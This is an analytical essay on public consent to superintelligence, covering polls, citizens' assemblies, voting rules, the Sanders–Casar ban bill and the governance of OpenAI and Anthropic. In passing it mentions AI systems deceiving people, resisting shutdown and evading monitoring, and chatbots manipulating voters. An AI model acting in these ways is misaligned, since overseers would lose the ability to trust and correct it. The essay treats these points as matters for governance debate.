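*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls. The last three columns give the share of respondents who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, shortened | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | Not published | Not published |
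| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
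| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep or speed up the current pace of AI research and development? | 55% | 68% | 41% |

The margins of error run from 2.5 to 3.5 points, so chance alone does not explain the spread. Quinnipiac and CBS both offered respondents the choice of stopping or slowing down, about a week apart, and their combined totals for the two options differ by 22 points. In the CBS poll, 12 percent chose "stop", compared with 30 percent in Quinnipiac's. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Quinnipiac's option was to stop until the systems' safety had been evaluated, while CBS gave no reason or end date for stopping.

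None of the five questions mentions superintelligence, but a later Bryson Gillette survey does. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September 2026 opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. This does not show a fall from 64 percent a year earlier, because the question and the population were both different.

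The best evidence on how wording affects poll results comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The survey asked people to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same kind of ban by 66 percent to 21. In the same sample, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Part of the gap between 82 and 21 percent exists because a ban on anything better than today's models is much stricter than a ban on superhuman ones. People also find it easy to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative.

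### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said at the launch that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but that FLI had. FLI's survey covered 2,000 Americans, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. The signatories do not specify whose buy-in counts. If a majority of Americans were enough to lift the ban, everyone else would have to live with the result, while a worldwide majority could lift it even if every American voted no.

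They don't give a threshold either, and Bryson Gillette's figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. If scientists reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe, the 34 percent who were waiting for proof might drop their objection. If they and the ambivalent 16 percent joined the 16 percent already in favor, support would reach 66 percent. That is a clear majority, but just short of two thirds of all adults. If a two-thirds rule counted only people with an opinion, support would be 66 out of 96, or 69 percent, and the ban would end.

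Whoever writes the referendum question could also influence the result. FLI campaigns for a prohibition, while an AI company would probably ask about benefits such as cures for cancer. Judging by the AI Policy Institute's results, a government could win or lose a referendum on banning more powerful AI, without being dishonest, depending on what voters expected to happen after a "no". A ban would probably pass if the alternative were no regulation and fail if it were mandatory standards.

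The hardest question is whether the public could withdraw its consent. A patient can do so before an operation, and voters can remove a government after a few years. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but not for restoring it. If superintelligence proved hard to shut down, later votes against it might have no effect. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for lifting the ban than for restoring it, and to seek consent separately for each more capable generation of models.

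### A global citizens' assembly

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only broad indications of what people want. A citizens' assembly is meant to produce more considered views by having ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and debate it before reaching a conclusion. Ireland and France have held such assemblies.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a global citizens' assembly. It appeared eleven days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and for "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that this agreement is enough, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will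 take the lead, and the companies use that fear to argue against binding rules at home.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. If several hunters all stay at their posts, they can catch a stag that will feed everyone for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, so one leaves only for fear that another will.

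Suppose two companies each gain 5 if both slow down, 2 from racing whatever the other does, and nothing from slowing down alone. A company should then slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. Good enough evidence about the rival would give it reason to slow down without anyone forcing it. Landemore and Tang argue that such assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments might be a more credible witness.

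The argument depends on the payoffs, however. If winning the race alone were worth 8 rather than 2, each company would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and proof that the rival had slowed down would make racing more tempting. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests a payoff closer to 8 than 2. Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead which might ruin everyone, including the leader, is not worth much. They may be right, but this would slow the race only if the people running it believed it too.

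### Selection, mandate and legal force

The assembly is supposed to represent the diversity of humanity. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. A random draw of 1,000 people from the whole world would include, on average, about 178 from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. Under a two-thirds rule, 334 members could block a decision, so the Indian and Chinese members could block one together, while the Americans would need nearly 300 allies. Members from countries without free speech might also hesitate to vote against their governments, which would weaken the independence the proposal relies on.

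Because an assembly's members are drawn at random, chance can also decide close votes. If 68 percent of the world would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, an assembly of 1,000 would still fall short of a two-thirds majority nearly one time in five, and an assembly of 100 nearly two times in five.

The assembly would set the pace of frontier AI, meaning how quickly companies move on to more capable models. This is a broader task than giving or refusing consent to superintelligence, and it would need regular decisions. The assembly could do part of this work in advance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set the bounds within which officials may act in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, members might decide that developers must stop if a model evades its monitoring, and officials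 could then apply the rule on the day this happens.

An assembly independent of governments lacks legal force, so it cannot send inspectors or fine anyone. Landemore acknowledges this weakness in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from the previous month. It proposes a process that ends in a global citizens' assembly and produces a "constitution" for AI. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, this constitution could not be enforced in court, but governments and campaigners would cite it. Countries that ignored it would damage their reputations and might also be excluded from joint safety research or chip-supply arrangements. Landemore concedes that plenty of countries violate the Universal Declaration every day. A country with most of the world's AI chips would also have the least to fear from exclusion.

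The August plan would start with a consultation through chatbots, because only they can reach hundreds of millions of people within months. Live online discussions among participants would follow, then national assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and finally a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. Starting with chatbots would make the companies that the public might want to restrain responsible for collecting its views. Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a representative sample. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries, which found that the models often expressed values more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. The slower stages are meant to correct for these biases, if there is time for them.

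*World citizen assembly about AI announcement* raises a different concern about timing. A climate assembly in the early 1970s might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait, and governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. A single early assembly on AI could do similar damage, especially since, by the announcement's guess, safety would not come up in most countries unless somebody put it on the agenda.

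### Advice and vetoes

Existing exercises of this kind have only given advice. Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality service, and later held two forums on generative AI. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never grew to match the company's reach. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles with the help of about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with some outside experts and input from the model. In each case the company chose the topic and could have ignored the answer.

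The Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026 had even less formal power, despite its name. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a Washington conference on AI legislation where Senator Bernie Sanders spoke.

An assembly would hold a veto only if someone with power over the companies promised in advance to obey it. A government could pass a law requiring the assembly's approval before any training run above a certain size starts. Companies could make a similar promise in their charters, perhaps through trustees who act for the public. Without such a promise, a global assembly could not stop a training run, though it could still embarrass a company or give a hesitant government political cover, which might matter a good deal.

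### Working out whether a group has consented

An assembly given this power would need a rule for turning its members' opinions into a decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules mathematically. In its model, each voter ranks a list of options and marks which ones are acceptable. The rule can then accept all, some or none of the options, and someone else, such as a government, chooses among those accepted.

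The simplest rule is an approval threshold, under which an option passes if at least a set share of voters, such as 60 percent, accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that judge every option separately while meeting a few basic conditions, such as treating all voters equally. But a threshold ignores how strongly people object. If 35 of 100 voters reject a policy, the result is the same whether they have 35 different mild complaints or all regard it as a catastrophe.

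The disapproval veto core is designed for the second case. It lets a united minority block its worst options, and the more voters it has, the more it can block. A group blocks an option if it meets two conditions:

- No member of the group finds the option acceptable.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

Suppose 100 voters rank ten policies on frontier AI, ranging from a complete ban to no rules at all. Thirty-one of them find the same three policies unacceptable and rank them last, in any order. All 31 therefore prefer the other seven policies, a share of 0.70, to each of those three. The group can block all three, whatever the other 69 voters want, because 0.70 is greater than one minus the group's share of the voters, which is 0.69. A group of 30 could not block all three, because 0.70 is not greater than 0.70.

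The protection shrinks when there are fewer options. With only two, the group prefers half of them (a share of 0.50) to the one it dislikes, so it needs more than half the voters to block that one.

| Options on the ballot | Voters out of 100 needed to block the option they all rank last |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 |

A yes-or-no referendum on superintelligence would therefore give minorities no protection under this rule. Forty-nine percent of voters could believe that superintelligence would kill them and still lose. Adding options such as mandatory testing or a ban with medical exceptions would help.

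But whoever writes the list gains power over the result. If the ballot offered a ban, mandatory standards or no rules, 34 voters could block the ban. If the organisers replaced the ban with eight slightly different bans, the same 34 could block at most three of them, and blocking all eight would take 81 voters. An independent body would have to write the list, or at least remove near-duplicates.

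The AI Policy Institute's survey allows a rough test with real opinions. In forced choices, 78 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 63 percent preferred a ban to no regulation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41 percent (78 + 63 − 100) put no regulation last. With three options, a little over a third of people can block one, so this group could block no regulation if they all found it unacceptable. At most 17 percent put the ban last, too few to block it in the same way, even though most people preferred standards.

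A serious weakness of the veto core is that it can accept options that hardly anyone likes, as long as no group is united enough against them. When Dong and colleagues tested it on survey data from political elections, typically only 4 percent of voters approved of the least popular option it accepted. They therefore propose comparing the size of the objecting group with the number of voters who approve of the option, instead of with all voters. Every option that passes then has the support of at least half the voters, and small minorities keep roughly the same power as before.

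This version protects minorities even in a yes-or-no referendum. If 66 of 100 voters accept superintelligence and 34 reject it, the ratio of opponents to supporters is 0.515, just over the 0.50 needed to block it. With 33 opponents the ratio is 0.493, which is too low, so approval effectively requires a two-thirds majority. But if the 66 supporters find a ban equally unacceptable, they can block that too, and neither option passes. The default would then apply, as it would under the supermajority rules that treat both sides alike, where Goodin and List found the same difficulty.

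Majority rule also did badly in some of the tests. In one dataset of 319 small votes on which AI-generated answers to ethical questions were acceptable, 50 votes let through at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. None of the datasets concerned whether to build more powerful AI, and opinions on that question may be more united or more divided. The model also assumes that people answer honestly. A group that merely disliked a policy could call it unacceptable, and some groups would do so on a question with trillions of dollars at stake.

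### Should the public have a veto?

Supporters of public consent argue that nobody may expose others to a grave risk without asking them. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that will probably succeed. According to Rost, prominent researchers have applied this principle to superintelligence, arguing that building it without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. A signatory of the FLI statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

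Developers' greater knowledge of AI does not defeat the case for public consent. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert does not make someone the boss. An engineer may be the best judge of how likely a dam is to burst, but the people living below it still have a claim to decide whether to accept that risk.

Taken literally, though, the principle would give each of the world's eight billion people a veto, because AI developers would have to ask every person, as the surgeon asks each patient. Thirty percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents said "never", so we already know that some people would refuse. Any workable scheme must replace individual consent with some form of collective consent, which would expose the people who lost the vote to a risk they refused. Supporters can reply that this is true of every democratic decision and still much better than asking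 nobody. I think that is right, but it means the argument supports a high threshold and protection for minorities more than a right to refuse.

A public veto would also affect people who did not agree to it. In the same poll, 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a step below superhuman AI. If a veto delayed a cure by ten years, some patients would die waiting for it. The case for making prohibition the default depends on the harm from superintelligence being much worse than the harm from delay, or irreversible, and many of the signatories believe it would be both.

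A common objection is that most voters don't understand the subject. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and only 24 percent scored in the top group. Fewer than half knew that AI systems can deceive people. But 72 percent of the high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test gave points for knowing about deception and resistance to shutdown, and people who know about those are likely to be worried. People who called themselves experts or worked in the industry were more favorable to development, and 52 percent of AI workers supported unrestricted development. This may be because they know more or have more to gain.

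Manipulation could be a greater danger than ignorance. The companies seeking consent run chatbots that a billion people use each month, and Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition of superintelligence includes being better than humans at persuasion. If a vote is held late in the process, voters could be getting most of their advice from the product they are voting on. An assembly that meets in person and hears evidence from both sides is easier to protect from manipulation than a referendum, though lobbyists also have fewer people to persuade.

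The other objection is that democracies already have elected governments to make such decisions. Legislators have staff, access to secret information and time to study a question. They can negotiate with other countries, and voters can remove them. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot answers to nobody after it disbands. But elected governments have so far done little in response to the polls. Majorities of Americans want AI development to slow down, but Trump rejects the idea and Congress has passed no law requiring it. This may be partly because people can hold an opinion on AI without basing their vote on it. National governments, however democratic, also don't represent the foreigners whom their companies put at risk.

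### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most direct attempt at legislation is a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. An earlier draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated March 2026, quoted the FLI statement among the reasons for action. The two lawmakers announced the newer bill on 3 September, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on 23 September.

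Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill's definition covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. FLI's definition requires AI to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the bill would apply much earlier, and a strict regulator might apply it to some of the best models of 2026. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, which researchers have already observed in controlled tests.

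The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

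The department would hold the veto over releases, and Congress would hold the veto over superintelligence. Although the ban, unlike the FLI statement, has no condition for lifting it, it would be less entrenched in practice, because a later Congress could repeal it like any other law, without a scientific consensus or a public vote. The pause would be harder to escape in the short run, since it lasts until the department exists and has issued its rules. A president who opposed the pause would have a strong incentive to set up the department quickly and have it write lenient rules.

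Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong public support for the bill. A ban did poorly in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but the two results are compatible because respondents to that survey had to choose between a ban and safety standards, while the bill combines them. Several employees of leading AI companies have also endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

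Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some critics, including people in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the government would have to seek such an agreement, but the pause would take effect even if other countries had not signed. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

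## Company charters: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a public purpose into their governing documents and given someone the power to defend it. Each arrangement covers only one company, but the people who hold these powers could use them now. The Sanders–Casar bill cannot restrain anyone until Congress passes it, and MIRI's treaty exists only as a draft.

In an ordinary corporation, the board of directors hires and fires the chief executive. Anthropic points out in a 2023 account of its own governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have good reason to put financial returns first. Someone who owns no shares has no say in who runs the company, even if its AI harms them.

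### The legal tools

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors may pursue that purpose alongside profit, as lawyers who helped design Anthropic's structure explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, in the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public. At that price $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, so a well-funded campaign group could buy enough to sue. It would probably lose, because the law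 protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

Companies can add stronger protection by giving a nonprofit or a trust the right to choose directors, usually through a special share. Special shares can also carry a veto. In 2018 the owners of the search engine Ecosia gave such a share to an outside foundation, which can now block a sale of the company. A charter can also require a supermajority for amendments, and a regulator can impose conditions before allowing a reorganisation.

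| Tool | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter demands more |
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, or a state attorney general if the board neglects its mission | The nonprofit's board, if no attorney general stops it |
| Control by a trust | The trustees, and anyone whom the trust agreement allows to sue them | Whoever can amend the trust agreement |
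| Special share | Its holder | Usually nobody without the holder's consent |
| Supermajority for amendments | Stockholders, in court | The required supermajority |
| Conditions set by a regulator | The regulator, in court | The regulator and the company together |

Members of the public appear nowhere in the table. Their nearest substitute is the attorney general, who supervises charities on their behalf.

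### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says that its primary duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's stated reason is that a race in the last stages could leave too little time for safety.

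This effectively gives a careful rival a veto over OpenAI's own programme, but OpenAI decides when the rival qualifies. Suppose Anthropic seemed to have a 60 percent chance of building AGI by the end of 2028. OpenAI could reply that its own chance was 70 percent, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to deserve help. The Charter names no outside judge. The promise also creates a commitment problem, because it applies when the race is closest and OpenAI would gain most by breaking it.

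The promise also has a weak legal basis. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several outside advocates, explains that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which describes the principles it "will use" to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is somewhat firmer, listing the use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. A department official called the Charter one of the key concessions the state had won.

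In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omitted the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. The Charter took almost the opposite approach, committing OpenAI to put its efforts behind the safest project. OpenAI has left the old Charter on its website, which may be enough to satisfy the duty to publish it. A court would have to decide whether a company that follows newer principles still "uses" the old ones, and only the attorneys general are well placed to raise the question.

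### November 2023: the board against its staff

OpenAI's board has tried to use its power against the company's leadership once. In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business. Investors had put their money into a subsidiary and had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The board had clear authority to dismiss him, and nobody could outvote it.

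The board still lost within five days. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing the board. Microsoft, the largest investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion.

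The directors had no way to stop OpenAI's staff from leaving if they refused to reinstate Altman. The board would then have kept its authority over a company with few employees left. Most of the staff might have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's models and was not controlled by a nonprofit. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

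Such a board might still be able to stop something in other circumstances. In this case, the directors gave the staff very little explanation, and the dispute was over a person's job. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A board that delayed one model and published test results showing why would give employees much less reason to resign. But the episode suggests that directors need allies among the staff, or at least a case they can make in public, before they use their formal powers.

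### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its business independent of its nonprofit, which would then have done only charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. After months of negotiation, OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board through a special class of shares.

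As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, give other shares a vote on directors or weaken the Foundation's special rights.

The other shareholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with about 26 percent of the common stock. If all shares carry equal votes and the Foundation votes no, the others need 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two thirds. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, they would need 78 percent. They could then remove three directors a year from a board of nine. This could pressure a board that resists them, but the Foundation, not the investors, would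 choose the replacements.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. So when the Foundation's board considers dismissing the company's directors, most of its members are judging themselves. The agreements require annual training on when each duty applies. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart, and warns that the power to appoint and dismiss would mean little if the directors' main loyalty were to the company.

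On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, including lobbying against AI laws, they may weigh the mission against profit. The Foundation also gave up two earlier protections, which reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### A committee that can halt a release

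The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, holds the closest thing OpenAI has to a veto over AI development. It can order the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see whatever its directors see.

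The California agreement leaves unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's approval before releasing a model or may release it unless the committee objects in time. The promise of "an effective approval right" over safety and security suggests the first reading, but the agreement also describes a power to halt releases, which suggests the second. The difference could decide whether a model is released if the committee has not finished its review by the launch date. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI had not made it public when Not For Private Gain called for its disclosure in November 2025.

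It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development presumably includes training, but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. If the committee can act only at release, the company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

Halting a release would also be expensive for the committee's parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a delay that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost it about $13 billion on paper. The Foundation would also get extra shares if OpenAI's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. It adds that part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and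 experts of their own.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business is "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This is a little unfair to the directors who tried to discipline the company's chief executive in 2023, but their failure supports his doubt that the control works.

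### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and according to its mission, OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. In principle, as Not For Private Gain explains, the attorney general of Delaware or California could go to court if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They could also act if the Foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission. This makes them the only officials outside OpenAI with a clear legal right to defend its public purpose.

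The attorneys general mostly have powers to monitor OpenAI and to sue. Senior executives must be available to meet the California Attorney General every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The California Attorney General can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the plan, but must persuade a court to stop it. The notice requirement does not explicitly mention giving up the special shares altogether, though this would presumably count as a change of control. The Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

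The agreement has no end date. Neither side can cancel it alone, but California and OpenAI could cancel it together without asking anyone else. Voters elect both attorneys general, which provides some democratic control, but only about half a percent of the world's people live in the two states. A future attorney general might also care more about keeping a large employer than about a risk that falls mostly on people elsewhere.

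### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, rather than an outside committee that can halt a release. The Trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner.

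Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, notes that Anthropic was putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to object in private before an appointment, though it does not give Amodei a veto.

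Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original group of trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others as of late October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January, was no longer on the list. With four trustees, an appointment needs three votes, so any two can block it.

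The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They act by choosing directors and giving advice, whereas OpenAI's committee could order the company to delay a release. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they would first have to persuade their four directors to vote against the release. If any refused, a majority of the trustees would have to agree to dismiss and replace them, and the four would then have to outvote the other three directors before the launch.

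The Trust gets advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's account mentions only notice, so the Trust's power to block decisions probably comes from its directors.

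That power depends on the Trust's board seats being filled. Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to a forum comment by Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found his seat still vacant on 7 October. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For more than four months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on a dangerous release. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, and their long delay makes a replacement within a week look optimistic.

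### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a second centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the sale, describes a single Class F share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. All ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, however many there are. Spreading Anthropic's shares around the world would therefore not spread control. Large partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares with no vote on general matters.

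If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders were left, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

Stockholders have always had some way to override the trustees. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) reports that one of the two routes in effect until November 2025 required 75 percent of the voting power. That figure comes from an automated source check that only partly confirmed it, so it is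 best treated as a rough guide.

The September 2026 certificate of incorporation contains no such override. In it, loops found only a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which requires the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. According to the lawyers who helped design the Trust, that agreement also lets the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders enforce it against the trustees, but they did not mention any such right for the public.

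Class F shares change what a supermajority of general votes would mean. If the old 75 percent threshold applied to those votes, the founders would need only half of the Class A votes to reach it, and they own many Class A shares themselves. All other shareholders combined have less than 50 percent of the general votes, so they could never reach it alone. Any threshold above one half gives the founders a veto over weakening the Trust, but also makes them the only group that could realistically weaken it.

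Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. This has some merit, since staff who can win a vote don't need to threaten to destroy the company. But it means the trustees can protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its own leaders. If the founders and most employees were convinced that a model was safe and the trustees were not, the trustees would probably be overruled.

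Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once the founders' share lapses, but describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds are mainly in global health, national security, economics and physics, whereas the original five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Once the share lapsed, the board would also divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T share.

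### Stronger protection

Disclosure would be the easiest improvement. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which could limit whom the Trust may appoint. Anyone relying on the Trust needs to know how many votes are required to abolish it. Not For Private Gain made similar requests of OpenAI and also called for the Foundation to have a chief executive from outside the company.

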